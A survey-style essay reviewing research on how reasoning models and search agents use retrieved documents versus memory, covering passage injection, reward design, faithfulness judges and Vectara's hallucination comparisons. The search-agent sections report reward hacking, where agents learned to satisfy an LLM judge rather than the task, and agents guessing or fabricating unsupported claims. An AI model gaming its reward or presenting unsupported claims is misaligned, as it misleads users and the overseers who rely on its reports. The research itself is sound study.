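Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025, *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*) changed mathematics and programming problems while models were reasoning about them. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when a change arrived late in the reasoning, often because the models doubted the new information. Adding a short prompt solved this on the easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the harder tasks. The models could continue reasoning after that prompt, unlike Qwen3-14B after the instruction to verify.

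Reasoning again also has limits if the old conclusion stays in the context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed models incorrect solutions and told them to check each one before solving the problem again. On a set of difficult science questions, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 57.6% to 34.2%. GPT-5 and two Gemini models, which the researchers tested only on small sets of competition mathematics problems, lost at most about six points. On most of the tests, accuracy still dropped even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong.

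The two results are compatible because the questions differ. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that models sometimes failed, while Qwen3-14B had already found the intended answer in both versions of every passage. Reading a birthplace from a page is also easier than solving a difficult problem again. A system that searches the web might find a page that plainly corrects its earlier reasoning, or it might have to work out the correction from several sources while its old conclusion is still in the context.

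### Placing documents inside the reasoning

Another possible remedy is to put the documents in the reasoning trace. Tang, Guo and colleagues call this passage injection in *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). They put the passages at the start of the reasoning section instead of in the prompt, with an instruction on how to use them, and the model continues from there. They hoped that a model which can correct its own reasoning would also notice errors in passages placed there.

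They tested four models with five retrieved passages per question. The scores are averages across four sets of questions, on a measure (F1) that gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer:

| Model | Passages in the prompt | Only the instruction in the reasoning | Passages in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.45 | 38.60 | 40.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.29 | 40.19 | 41.31 |
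| Qwen3-32B | 40.56 | 39.77 | 43.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.63 | 43.55 | 43.84 |

Passage injection had the best average for every model, but for the two smaller Qwen3 models most of the gain came from the instruction alone. Outputs also became shorter, with Qwen3-32B's falling from 1,760 to 787 characters on PopQA. Shorter outputs leave less space for recalled facts, though nobody counted those facts.

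When the passages certainly contained the answer, injection helped the 8B model but made little difference to the larger ones. Tang and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gains to better resistance to poor passages. Injection still improved the scores in a test that used randomly chosen, almost certainly irrelevant passages, so the models must have given more correct answers from memory. Those answers would be true but unsupported by the passages.

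Their test with false passages rewards answering from memory even more directly. In one example, a passage places Northern Ireland in the United States. The model repeats the error when the passage is in the prompt, but answers "United Kingdom" when the passage is in the reasoning. The researchers count the second answer as a success, whereas Li and colleagues' measure would count it as a failure to follow the evidence. If the passage had been right and the model's memory wrong, a stronger tendency to correct passages from memory could have made the answer worse.

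## Search agents rewarded for correct answers, and the reports they write

In the experiments described so far, the researchers or a fixed retriever chose the documents. A search agent writes its own queries and decides when it has enough information to answer. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent reasons about what information is still missing and writes a query, and the search tool returns a set of passages. The reasoning and the passages stay in the context for the next step, and the agent gets a single score at the end.

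A search agent can use what it remembers to decide what to search for. If it recalls Ines Falk's name while reasoning about the Velmark Bridge, it can search for her and may find a page confirming that she was the architect, which gives the remembered claim a source. But it can also give her name without running that search, and its training affects which it does.

### Why a remembered answer earns full marks

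Many studies of search agents use Search-R1 as their reference point. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the more successful attempts more likely. With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, one attempt goes like this:

1. The agent receives a question from Natural Questions or HotpotQA.
2. It writes some reasoning, followed by a search query or an answer.
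3. If it wrote a query, the search tool returns passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the agent reasons again.
4. Once it answers, a program compares the answer with the reference. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
5. The algorithm adjusts the weights according to the reward. It ignores the words in the retrieved passages, since the agent did not write them.

The reward depends only on the match in step 4. If the reference answer is "Ines Falk", the agent receives a reward of 1 whether it read her name on a page or remembered it. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't show whether the agent used its search results or searched needlessly and then answered from memory. It proposes to address this by estimating, from the model's internal representations, whether the model could have answered without searching and how much its answer relied on the passages.

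Search-R1's prompt lets the agent answer as soon as it needs no more outside knowledge. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists faults that appear when agents are rewarded only for the final answer, including answering without searching even when the question calls for up-to-date information.

The incentive is stronger when the evidence is missing. As in Ma and Hewitt's training on trivia questions, declining earns no more than a wrong answer, so guessing is the better choice even with a 1% chance of being right. *EchoSpec* (2026) measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1's method and testing it on new questions whose evidence had been deleted. Within 100 training steps, the model went from declining 47% of these questions to declining between 3% and 14%, depending on the training run. The additional answers may include guesses as well as remembered facts, but either way the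 user gets an answer without evidence.

A model that answers from memory earns this reward only when it remembers correctly, and how often it does depends on the questions. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from Search-R1's developers in which a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine answered 53.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and Search-R1 answered 63.8%. On MuSiQue, the figures were 8.3% and 19.6%. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 harder questions for which some agents had found the key evidence and others had not. The agents that found it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Memory alone almost never produced the answer to these questions, although it may have helped some agents write better queries.

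### Three measures of an agent's reasoning

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how closely an agent's reasoning follows its searches. They defined three measures, each scored from 0 to 1:

- The document score (their name is Information-Think faithfulness) measures whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges each piece of reasoning alongside the passages before it.
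- The query score (Think-Search) measures whether a query follows from the reasoning just before it. Claude judges this too.
- The answer score (Think-Answer) measures whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer. A program checks whether the text of the answer appears there.

They applied the measures to Search-R1 and two similar agents, ReSearch and DeSA. The table shows the results on HotpotQA. One version of Search-R1 was also rewarded during training for correctly formatted output, and the two versions of ReSearch started from different versions of Qwen2.5.

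| Agent | Correct answers | Document score | Query score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 0.564 | 0.817 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1, format reward | 43.6% | 0.236 | 0.827 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch, base | 40.6% | 0.586 | 0.808 | 0.912 |
| ReSearch, instruct | 43.5% | 0.567 | 0.715 | 0.846 |
| DeSA, 7B | 42.4% | 0.160 | 0.256 | 0.485 |

The agents differ by only three percentage points in accuracy, but their document scores range from 0.160 to 0.586, so a user can't tell from accuracy alone how differently they treat what they find. Scores were higher on Natural Questions, where most questions need only one fact, and Search-R1's document score was 0.685.

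Zhou and colleagues describe all these agents as trained on final answers alone. That is doubtful for DeSA, whose developers trained it to search and to answer separately, so its low scores are weaker evidence about answer-only rewards. All the agents also reasoned before answering, so the scores can't show what effect reasoning had.

### What a failed step contains

Search-R1's document score of 0.564 means the judge passed about 56% of the pieces of reasoning it read. Not all of the other 44% came from memory. Zhou and colleagues define proper use as a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from the new passages, but they told the judge to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, which is a much looser test.

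In one of the failed examples, the agent misreads a search result. The question asks for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search returns a short biography of the banker Walter Sachs, which names his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent writes that there is no information about her husband, repeats the same query and answers "partner", which was Walter's position at Goldman Sachs. It seems to have taken the wrong answer from the page rather than from memory.

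The version of Search-R1 with the format reward fails for another reason. After receiving passages, it often restates what it needs to find and searches again without discussing them, until it reaches the search limit and has to answer. On Natural Questions, 48.8% of its answers were correct, but its answer score was 0.032. Nearly all the correct answers must therefore have been missing from the reasoning just before them. The agent may have taken them directly from the passages or from its weights, and a reader could not tell which from its written reasoning.

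The judge's instructions don't require it to fail every step that contains a remembered fact, so the share of failed steps isn't an upper limit on how often such facts appear. For example, an agent could write that the page gives the bridge's opening date but not its architect, then add from memory that the architect was Ines Falk. This reasoning clearly considers the page, so it could pass. The score also counts some failures that involve no memory, and it has no separate category for the model's own knowledge, unlike the labels GPT-4o-mini gave Qwen3's traces.

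The judging is fairly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with 87 of 100 labels that one of the researchers assigned by hand, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.74. However, there was no second annotator, and the check covered only judgments about whether the reasoning considers the passages. The scores also vary between parts of the study. Search-R1's document score on HotpotQA is 0.564 with Claude as judge, 0.575 with a smaller judging model, and 0.614 in a later comparison. Small differences between agents, such as 0.564 versus 0.586, are therefore not meaningful.

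### Adding a reward for using the documents

Zhou and colleagues then changed the reward to make Search-R1 use its passages more. Calling Claude for every step of training would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a smaller model to imitate Claude's judgments. They collected 27,000 pieces of Search-R1's reasoning with the preceding passages, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label them, and used 24,000 of them to train a version of Qwen2.5-14B. The smaller model's labels matched 91 of the 100 human labels.

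The full reward is a weighted sum:

R = 1.0 × correct answer + 0.05 × document score + 0.02 × answer score

The researchers left out the query score because it was already high. During the first pass through the training questions, they rewarded only correct answers. They then gradually raised the weights of the two new rewards over half a pass and kept them at full strength for the rest of training.

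The new terms have small weights, so a correct answer that ignores the passages still earns 1.0, whereas a wrong answer based carefully on them earns at most 0.07. If the page doesn't name the architect, the agent still earns far more reward by remembering Falk correctly than by leaving the question open. The new terms mainly favour correct answers with documented reasoning over correct answers without it. Raising either weight above 0.05 did not solve this, because accuracy fell.

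The table shows averages over seven sets of questions:

| Reward in training | Correct answers | Document score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1% | 0.608 |
| Plus document score, delayed | 44.7% | 0.697 |
| Plus answer score, delayed | 43.9% | 0.652 |
| Plus both, delayed | 44.5% | 0.693 |
| Plus document score from the start | 43.3% | 0.766 |

The delayed reward for document use improved both accuracy and how well the model used the passages. Three repeat runs gave accuracies between 44.2% and 44.6%, but the study reports no repeats of the original Search-R1, so it's hard to tell how much of the 1.6-point gain is due to chance.

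Starting the reward immediately gave the highest document score but almost no gain in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the agent learned to satisfy the judge instead of solving the task. The difference in document score was largest on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the delayed reward raised the score only from 0.349 to 0.354 and the immediate one raised it to 0.595. A developer who values verifiable reasoning over accuracy might therefore prefer to start the reward immediately, if the higher score reflects a real improvement.

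That is uncertain because the same judge apparently supplied the reward and measured the result. The agent may partly have learned which phrases satisfy this judge, such as "Based on the search results" at the start of each piece of reasoning. That phrase appears in the failed Goldman example, so it isn't enough by itself. The earlier comparison of agents used a different judge, but the researchers did not use that judge to measure the gains from the new reward.

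### Correct answers without enough evidence

A more direct test for answers from memory is to check whether the agent had enough evidence when it answered correctly. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) trained a small agent based on Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for correct answers. They then used a language model to judge whether the agent's reasoning and documents together contained enough to derive the right answer.

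The agent answered 261 of 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA correctly, 16 of them without sufficient content. On MuSiQue, it answered 93 of 500 correctly, all with sufficient content. These counts may understate how often the agent answered correctly from memory, because a fact it recalls in its reasoning counts as part of the content, which could then be judged sufficient. The 16 cases are mainly answers whose necessary facts appeared nowhere in the text before them.

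Most answers given without sufficient content were wrong, including 125 of 141 on 2WikiMultihopQA and all 280 on MuSiQue. In one case, the agent was asked where the founder of Leister Technologies was born. It confused him with Louis Leitz, who founded a different company, and answered "Ingersheim" instead of "Wilhelmshaven". Of the errors that He and colleagues classified, 30.2% came from mistaking irrelevant results for the right ones. The agent would have avoided some of these errors if it had learned to decline to answer, but its reward did not encourage declining.

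He et al. added rewards for gathering sufficient content, for sound reasoning and for correcting wrong answers. Their schedule reverses the one in *Beyond Correctness*: the extra rewards apply from the start and fade out around the last tenth of training, when the reward for a correct answer takes over. The new agent was more accurate than earlier ones, but its sufficiency reward again counts content from the reasoning as well as from the documents, so an agent could earn it by writing down a remembered fact.

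A larger share of correct answers without full evidence appears in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, GPT-5 read complete records of search agents' work and classified the errors. One agent, based on GPT-5-mini, was tested on XBench-DS, a set of 100 questions that require several searches. GPT-5 judged that 75 of its runs stopped before the agent had all the evidence it needed, six had other errors, and 19 had none. The agent still answered 41 questions correctly. Even if all 25 of the other runs ended in a correct answer, at least 16 correct answers must have come from runs that stopped too early.

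Those 16 answers could have come from memory, a good guess based on partial evidence, or runs that GPT-5 misjudged. On the same questions, an agent based on MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model trained for research tasks, stopped too early only once and got 73% right. The models were trained separately, so the comparison shows how widely agents vary but doesn't explain the difference.

### Checking the claims in long reports

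Deep research agents read dozens of web pages and then write reports of several pages, with citations, whereas the agents above mostly answer in a few words. A report on the Velmark Bridge might cover its construction, cost, architect and later repairs, and the agent could supply from memory any detail the sources lack.

Yu and colleagues also examined such reports. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a collection of open-ended research requests, and ran two agent frameworks on them. Each framework manages an agent's planning, searching and writing. Open Deep Research ran with GPT-5 and Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-5 judged the complete records and could give one report several labels:

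| Problem in the report | Open Deep Research, GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claims without support in the retrieved evidence | 25% | 80% |
| Conflicting sources ignored, or one source favoured | 10% | 23% |
| Drift away from the request | 51% | 7% |
| None of these | 44% | 13% |

The researchers label unsupported claims "synthesis hallucination", which they define as an agent with insufficient evidence filling the gap from its parametric knowledge. However, the judging did not establish where the added material came from, so an invented figure would get the same label as a remembered one. The researchers themselves describe Step Deep Research as fabricating data.

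The percentages count reports, not claims, so a report with one unsupported sentence counts the same as a report with thirty. GPT-5 also judged reports that GPT-5 had written, which may have favoured Open Deep Research.

The gap between 25% and 80% can't be attributed to reasoning, because the model and the framework both changed. The framework alone can make a large difference. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in two frameworks on the same 24 research tasks. Its reports covered 45.4% of the expected content, on a weighted scale, in one framework and 57.1% in the other, which allowed many more searches.

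*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ReportBench, which compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited statements against the web. The second check tests whether a statement is accurate, not whether the report's sources support it, so an uncited fact from memory passes if any web page confirms it. According to the survey, no current benchmark both traces claims through their citations to the source passages and checks whether the sources are reliable.

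Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose measures for part of this chain: how many claims have a traceable source, whether the source supports them, whether the report discloses conflicts, and how much work it takes to check the report. They argue for these measures but don't apply them to any agents.

No audit found so far runs the same agent with reasoning on and off and checks the resulting reports against the pages it opened. The effect of reasoning on remembered claims in long cited reports is therefore unmeasured.

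### Evidence that never reaches the report

DRBench Pro compares what agents retrieve with what they write. Huang and colleagues built 144 research tasks from links between Wikipedia articles and turned each link into an item that a good report might include. For a task about roguelikes, a genre of computer game, one item is that the genre is named after the 1980 game *Rogue*. One link further, another item is that Ken Arnold contributed to *Rogue*, and a third is that he wrote curses, a program library for drawing on text screens. The agents see only a general research question, not the items.

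On 24 of the tasks, the researchers tested seven models that used the same framework and the same fixed copy of Wikipedia. They checked which items the retrieved material fully covered, then which of those the final report still fully covered. Overall, 47.0% of the items fully covered in the retrieved material were no longer fully covered in the report. Qwen3.8 Max kept the most, 65.6%, and Qwen3.7 Plus the fewest, 36.4%. The models kept between 66% and 90% of items one link away from the main topic, but only 16% to 46% of those three links away.

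A missing item doesn't mean the model replaced it with something from memory. Suppose an agent retrieves the Velmark Bridge's opening date, cost and builder, but its report gives only the date. The report omits two of the three items, yet everything it states is supported. Another report could include all three items and still contain an unsupported claim if it adds Falk's name from memory. The 47.0% measures omission, and much of it may be sensible editing. Across all 144 tasks, the agents retrieved between 55 and 119 pages on average and wrote between 630 and 2,300 words.

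Omission could still matter for remembered claims. If a model loses track of a retrieved date while writing, it may supply one from memory, which may differ. Testing this would require comparing the report's statements, including those that match none of the items, with the retrieved pages.

The main DRBench Pro scores do not discourage answers from memory either. The judge receives the report and the list of items, and gives credit for an item whether or not the agent found it in a source. An agent that remembers Arnold's work on curses gets the same credit for it as one that read about it. The same data could help identify such cases, since an item that is in the report but not in the retrieved material must have come from memory, inference or a guess. Huang and colleagues counted only items that were retrieved but left out of the report. They also compared seven different models, so counting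 items that were reported but not retrieved would still not isolate the effect of reasoning.

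## DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 summarising the same documents

A summary is easier to check than a long research report because everything in it should come from one text. In early 2025, Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, had DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 summarise the same passages and measured how often each model's summaries included content that the passage did not support. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports that this hallucination rate was 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3.

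The passages came from Vectara's public ranking of language models, which used about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles. The prompt required the models to rely solely on the passage, so adding a remembered fact broke the instruction even if the fact was true. The summaries carried no citations, but readers normally assume that a summary contains only information from the original. Of the cases so far, this comes closest to measuring how often remembered facts enter text based on documents.

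In an August 2025 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, R1's summaries averaged 77 words, compared with 88 for V3, so R1 had less text in which to make errors.

### How the judges work

Vectara's judge is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a small language model trained only to compare texts. It takes a passage and a summary and returns a score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully consistent). Vectara's current method counts a summary as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5, so the hallucination rate is a share of summaries, not of individual claims.

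Vectara also used the judging method from FACTS Grounding, a Google test of whether answers stay within a supplied document. This method asks three general-purpose models for a verdict and averages the results. Vectara published the averages for each pair of judges, and ran the same comparison on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o:

| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
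| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

R1 had a higher hallucination rate than V3 under every judge, but the size of the gap varied. R1's rate was almost four times V3's under HHEM and about one and a half times V3's under FACTS. The FACTS gap is 11 to 14 summaries per thousand, and some of it could be chance. The three pairs also share judges, so they don't confirm the result independently. For the OpenAI models, the order reversed depending on the judge.

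Neither kind of judge is very accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on four sets of summaries. It used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported summaries and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. The open version of HHEM averaged 65.8% when judging whole summaries, and GPT-4o with the FACTS prompt averaged 76.6%. Vectara says its ranking used the more capable commercial version of HHEM, but Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, say it used the open one.

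Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. It sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth in the August 2025 table. Finding that a popular model hallucinates, and that HHEM detects this when other judges do not, helps promote HHEM. This is no reason to dismiss the figures, but outsiders cannot fully check them because HHEM's training details are confidential.

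### What R1 added

An unsupported statement can be true, as with Ines Falk and the Velmark Bridge. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, built a set of human-labelled summaries that separates such cases. Their annotators marked individual words and phrases with one of these labels:

- Benign: clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome.
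- Unwanted, intrinsic: the passage contradicts it.
- Unwanted, extrinsic: the passage neither supports nor implies it, and it isn't factual.
- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

Adding Falk's name to a summary of the page is benign if she designed the bridge and extrinsic if she didn't. Changing the opening date to 1931 is intrinsic. These boundaries are hard to apply. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.749 for clear cases but between 0.58 and 0.68 when the benign and questionable labels were included, even after the annotators had discussed their disagreements.

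For its follow-up, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, the company drew 50 passages at random from those where HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people then checked both summaries of each passage:

| | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a hallucination | 46 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Benign | 33 (71.7%) | 7 (36.8%) |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

The models had almost the same number of harmful hallucinations in this sample. R1 had more hallucinations overall, but nearly all of the difference came from additions that the annotators accepted as true. For example, one passage reads in full: "Weekly Idol. The show is hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and rapper Defconn." R1 called it a South Korean television show, which is correct but not in the passage. Another passage gave case numbers for an unnamed disease, which R1's summary identified as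 COVID-19.

R1 may have inferred some of the benign additions from the source instead of remembering them. For example, it wrote "cannabis" where a news report mentioned only plants in "an elaborate grow house", and a reader could infer the drug from the report. Even "South Korean" might be a guess from the host's name. The 33 cases include remembered facts, but Vectara did not count how many.

The sample also exaggerates the contrast between the models, as Vectara warns about the 71.7%. HHEM flagged R1 far more often overall, so in most of the 50 passages R1 had done badly and V3 had not. If HHEM's published agreement with the annotators covers these summaries, HHEM must have flagged R1's summary in at least 40 of the pairs and passed at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries in which they found a hallucination. In that case, V3's true rate was probably higher than 3.9%, and the fourfold gap is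 probably too large.

### Why the judges disagreed

The benign cases explain much of the difference between HHEM and FACTS. On R1's 50 summaries, the judgments of a language model using the FACTS prompt matched the annotators' 17% of the time, compared with 88% for HHEM. The language model apparently failed to flag additions that were true, perhaps because its training data contained the same facts. When Vectara instructed it to check each summary sentence by sentence, its agreement with the annotators rose to 78%. A judge with this weakness will undercount claims that the summarising model added from memory.

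Vectara concludes that HHEM is better than a language model at catching benign hallucinations. HHEM's 88% agreement with the annotators on R1's summaries is weak evidence for this, because a judge that flagged every summary in that sample would have agreed with them 92% of the time. On V3's summaries, HHEM agreed with the annotators 70% of the time, compared with 62% for a judge that passed every summary.

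On FaithBench, nearly all detectors were close to guessing. The commercial HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 55.3%, and the best method, which breaks each summary into claims and checks them with GPT-4o, had 62.3%. These figures are lower than they would be on ordinary passages, because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which popular detectors, including the open version of HHEM, disagreed. They also grouped benign additions with supported summaries, so detectors lost accuracy by flagging them.

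Tamber and colleagues got much better results with FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge other summaries of the same article that people have labelled. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% on FaithBench with this method, compared with 68.8% with the FACTS prompt. FaithJudge only works on articles that already have human-labelled summaries.

### Did the reasoning cause the additions?

The gap between R1 and V3 could come from their different training or from R1's reasoning trace. Vectara tried to separate these explanations by adding R1's trace for each passage to V3's prompt and telling V3 to use it for the summary. In another version, Vectara gave V3 only the instruction "Let's think step-by-step".

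| Model and prompt | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| R1 | 14.3% |
| V3 | 3.9% |
| V3 with R1's trace | 3.3% |
| V3 told to think step by step | 1.5% |

If R1's traces were full of remembered facts that a model would copy, V3's rate should have risen. Vectara concluded that reasoning did not seem to be the main cause and suggested that R1 was "overhelping", possibly because of its training. Vectara's head of developer relations, Ofer Mendelevitch, told Semafor that DeepSeek had not preserved R1's other abilities well enough while training it to reason, and that he expected the problem to be fixed quickly.

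The experiment is less conclusive than it looks because V3 read the trace as part of a new prompt. In Li and colleagues' tests with edited passages, models followed a trace far less when it was in the prompt than when they continued it as their own reasoning. Vectara also doesn't report whether phrases such as "South Korean" appeared in R1's traces or only in its summaries. A stronger test would have forced R1 to summarise with an empty trace, as Ma and Hewitt did with other models on trivia questions. If the rate had stayed near 14%, the additions would have to come from R1's weights and writing habits rather than its trace.

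Models can add true facts to a summary without first writing a reasoning trace. None of the ten models in FaithBench writes one by default, yet benign additions were the worst fault in 21.3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries and 13.3% of GPT-4o's. These rates apply only to FaithBench's difficult passages.

### Other pairs and later versions

At first, Vectara saw the same direction in other pairs. The table combines the rates from its follow-up with the average lengths from the August 2025 ranking. The reasoning model comes second in each pair:

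| Pair | Hallucination rate (HHEM) | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% → 14.3% | 88 → 77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% → 16.1% | 68 → 202 |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 1.5% → 2.4% | 78 → 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking (both experimental) | 1.3% → 1.8% | 60 → 73 |

QwQ's summaries were three times as long as those of the model it was compared with, which gave it many more chances to include something unsupported. The OpenAI and Google gaps are less than one percentage point, and the OpenAI gap reversed under FACTS. R1 therefore shows the only large increase that length can't partly explain. In its first report, Vectara considered it too early to draw conclusions about reasoning models in general.

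Within months, the gap between the DeepSeek models had disappeared. The May 2025 version of R1 had a hallucination rate of 7.7%, and the March 2025 version of V3 had a rate of 8.0%. R1 had improved, as Mendelevitch expected, but V3's rate had also about doubled, even though it had not gained a reasoning trace. Updates to a model's training can evidently change this rate as much as reasoning was supposed to, so the original rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3 describe two early versions rather than a lasting difference between the models.

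By late 2025, so many models scored well that the ranking no longer separated them, so Vectara rebuilt it. The new collection has more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. The new prompt is also more explicit. It forbids the model to infer anything or use its internal knowledge, limits the summary to a fifth of the original's length, and gives it a sentence to use if it can't summarise the text.

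Hallucination rates rose for most of the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, was at 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Vectara points out that the models above 10% are reasoning models. But they also differ from the models with the lowest rates in size, training and style, and the published results don't separate benign additions from other hallucinations.

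### More or less reasoning in the same model

The older ranking includes a few models at more than one reasoning setting, whereas the R1 and V3 test compared two different models. Reasoning did not consistently raise the rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 4.4% with reasoning off and 4.5% with it on. GPT-5's rate was 4.9% at minimal effort and 1.4% at high effort, although its summaries became slightly longer. For o4-mini, the rate was 6.8% at low effort, 4.6% at the default setting and 5.1% at high effort.

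Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found the opposite for GPT-5. They raised its reasoning effort from minimal to high on 100 how-to articles, 100 scientific papers and 100 tables. As effort increased, two automatic measures of faithfulness to the source, AlignScore and SummaC, both fell, while similarity to human-written summaries hardly changed. They interpret this as overthinking, in which the model elaborates instead of compressing.

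The two GPT-5 results may differ because of the documents, but the measures may also be unreliable. Yuan and Zhang found that SummaC scores tended to fall as summaries rephrased more of the source, so a lower score may reflect rephrasing rather than added facts. When they varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two measures gave conflicting results. On scientific papers, AlignScore, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.88 with reasoning off to 0.98 with a budget of 256 tokens, then fell to 0.75 with 1,024. SummaC was highest at 1,024 tokens. They ran each configuration only once per document and did not label the individual claims that changed.

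Yuan and Zhang also compared separate models. GPT-5 at medium effort had the highest average faithfulness, ahead of the non-reasoning GPT-4.1, whether GPT-4.1 had a plain prompt or used one of eight strategies that made it plan, extract or revise first. Human raters also judged GPT-5 the most faithful of the five systems they saw. They scored the five between 3.98 and 4.42, while a language model judge gave them all nearly perfect scores, between 4.96 and 4.99. The University of Hong Kong ranked 37 models and likewise found that reasoning models avoided hallucinations better than general-purpose ones, though its overall score mixes faithfulness to supplied material with factual accuracy.

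A test with newer models suggests that the effect depends on the type of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with extended thinking on and off and checked their answers against a defined reference world. A model can answer perceptual questions by reading the context carefully, but to answer causal questions it has to work out what would happen next.

| Model | Question type | Error rate, thinking off | Error rate, thinking on |
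|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Perceptual | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Perceptual | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Causal | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Causal | 20.1% | 25.2% |

Reasoning more than halved the error rate on questions the context answered, but raised it by four to five points on questions where the model had to go beyond the context. The paper's hypothesis is that a longer trace gives the model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states. Those would be faulty inferences rather than facts from training, so the increase isn't evidence of remembered claims. Summarising mostly resembles the perceptual questions, where reasoning reduced errors, and that reduction fits GPT-5's result on Vectara's short documents better than R1's.

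## OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on questions about people

The DeepSeek models had a text to summarise. In April 2025, OpenAI published results from a test in which its models answered questions about people from memory. They appear in the system card (the technical report released with a model) for o3 and o4-mini, where OpenAI (2025) compared the two with o1, an earlier reasoning model. The test, PersonQA, is OpenAI's own collection of questions about publicly available facts. The card also gives results on SimpleQA:

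| Test and measure | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 59% | 36% | 47% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 33% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 49% | 20% | 47% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 51% | 79% | 44% |

On PersonQA, o3 was more accurate than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It said o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes both more correct claims and more false ones, but that the cause needs more research.

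In the blog post *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, Willison (2025) quotes an earlier version of the card that had only the PersonQA results. He found the rise interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test.

### How many questions the models attempted

OpenAI's explanation depends on how often each model tried to answer, which the card doesn't report. The two rates allow an estimate, but only if we know what they are shares of. The card defines accuracy as whether the model answered correctly and the hallucination rate as how often it hallucinated, without giving a denominator. It also describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If both rates left out unanswered questions, they should add up to 100%, but o1's add up to 63%. That leaves three possibilities:

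| Accuracy is a share of | Hallucination rate is a share of | o1 attempted | o1 wrong, of attempts | o3 attempted | o3 wrong, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | All questions | 63% | 25% | 92% | 36% |
| All questions | Attempts | 56% | 16% | 88% | 33% |
| Attempts | All questions | 30% | 53% | 80% | 41% |

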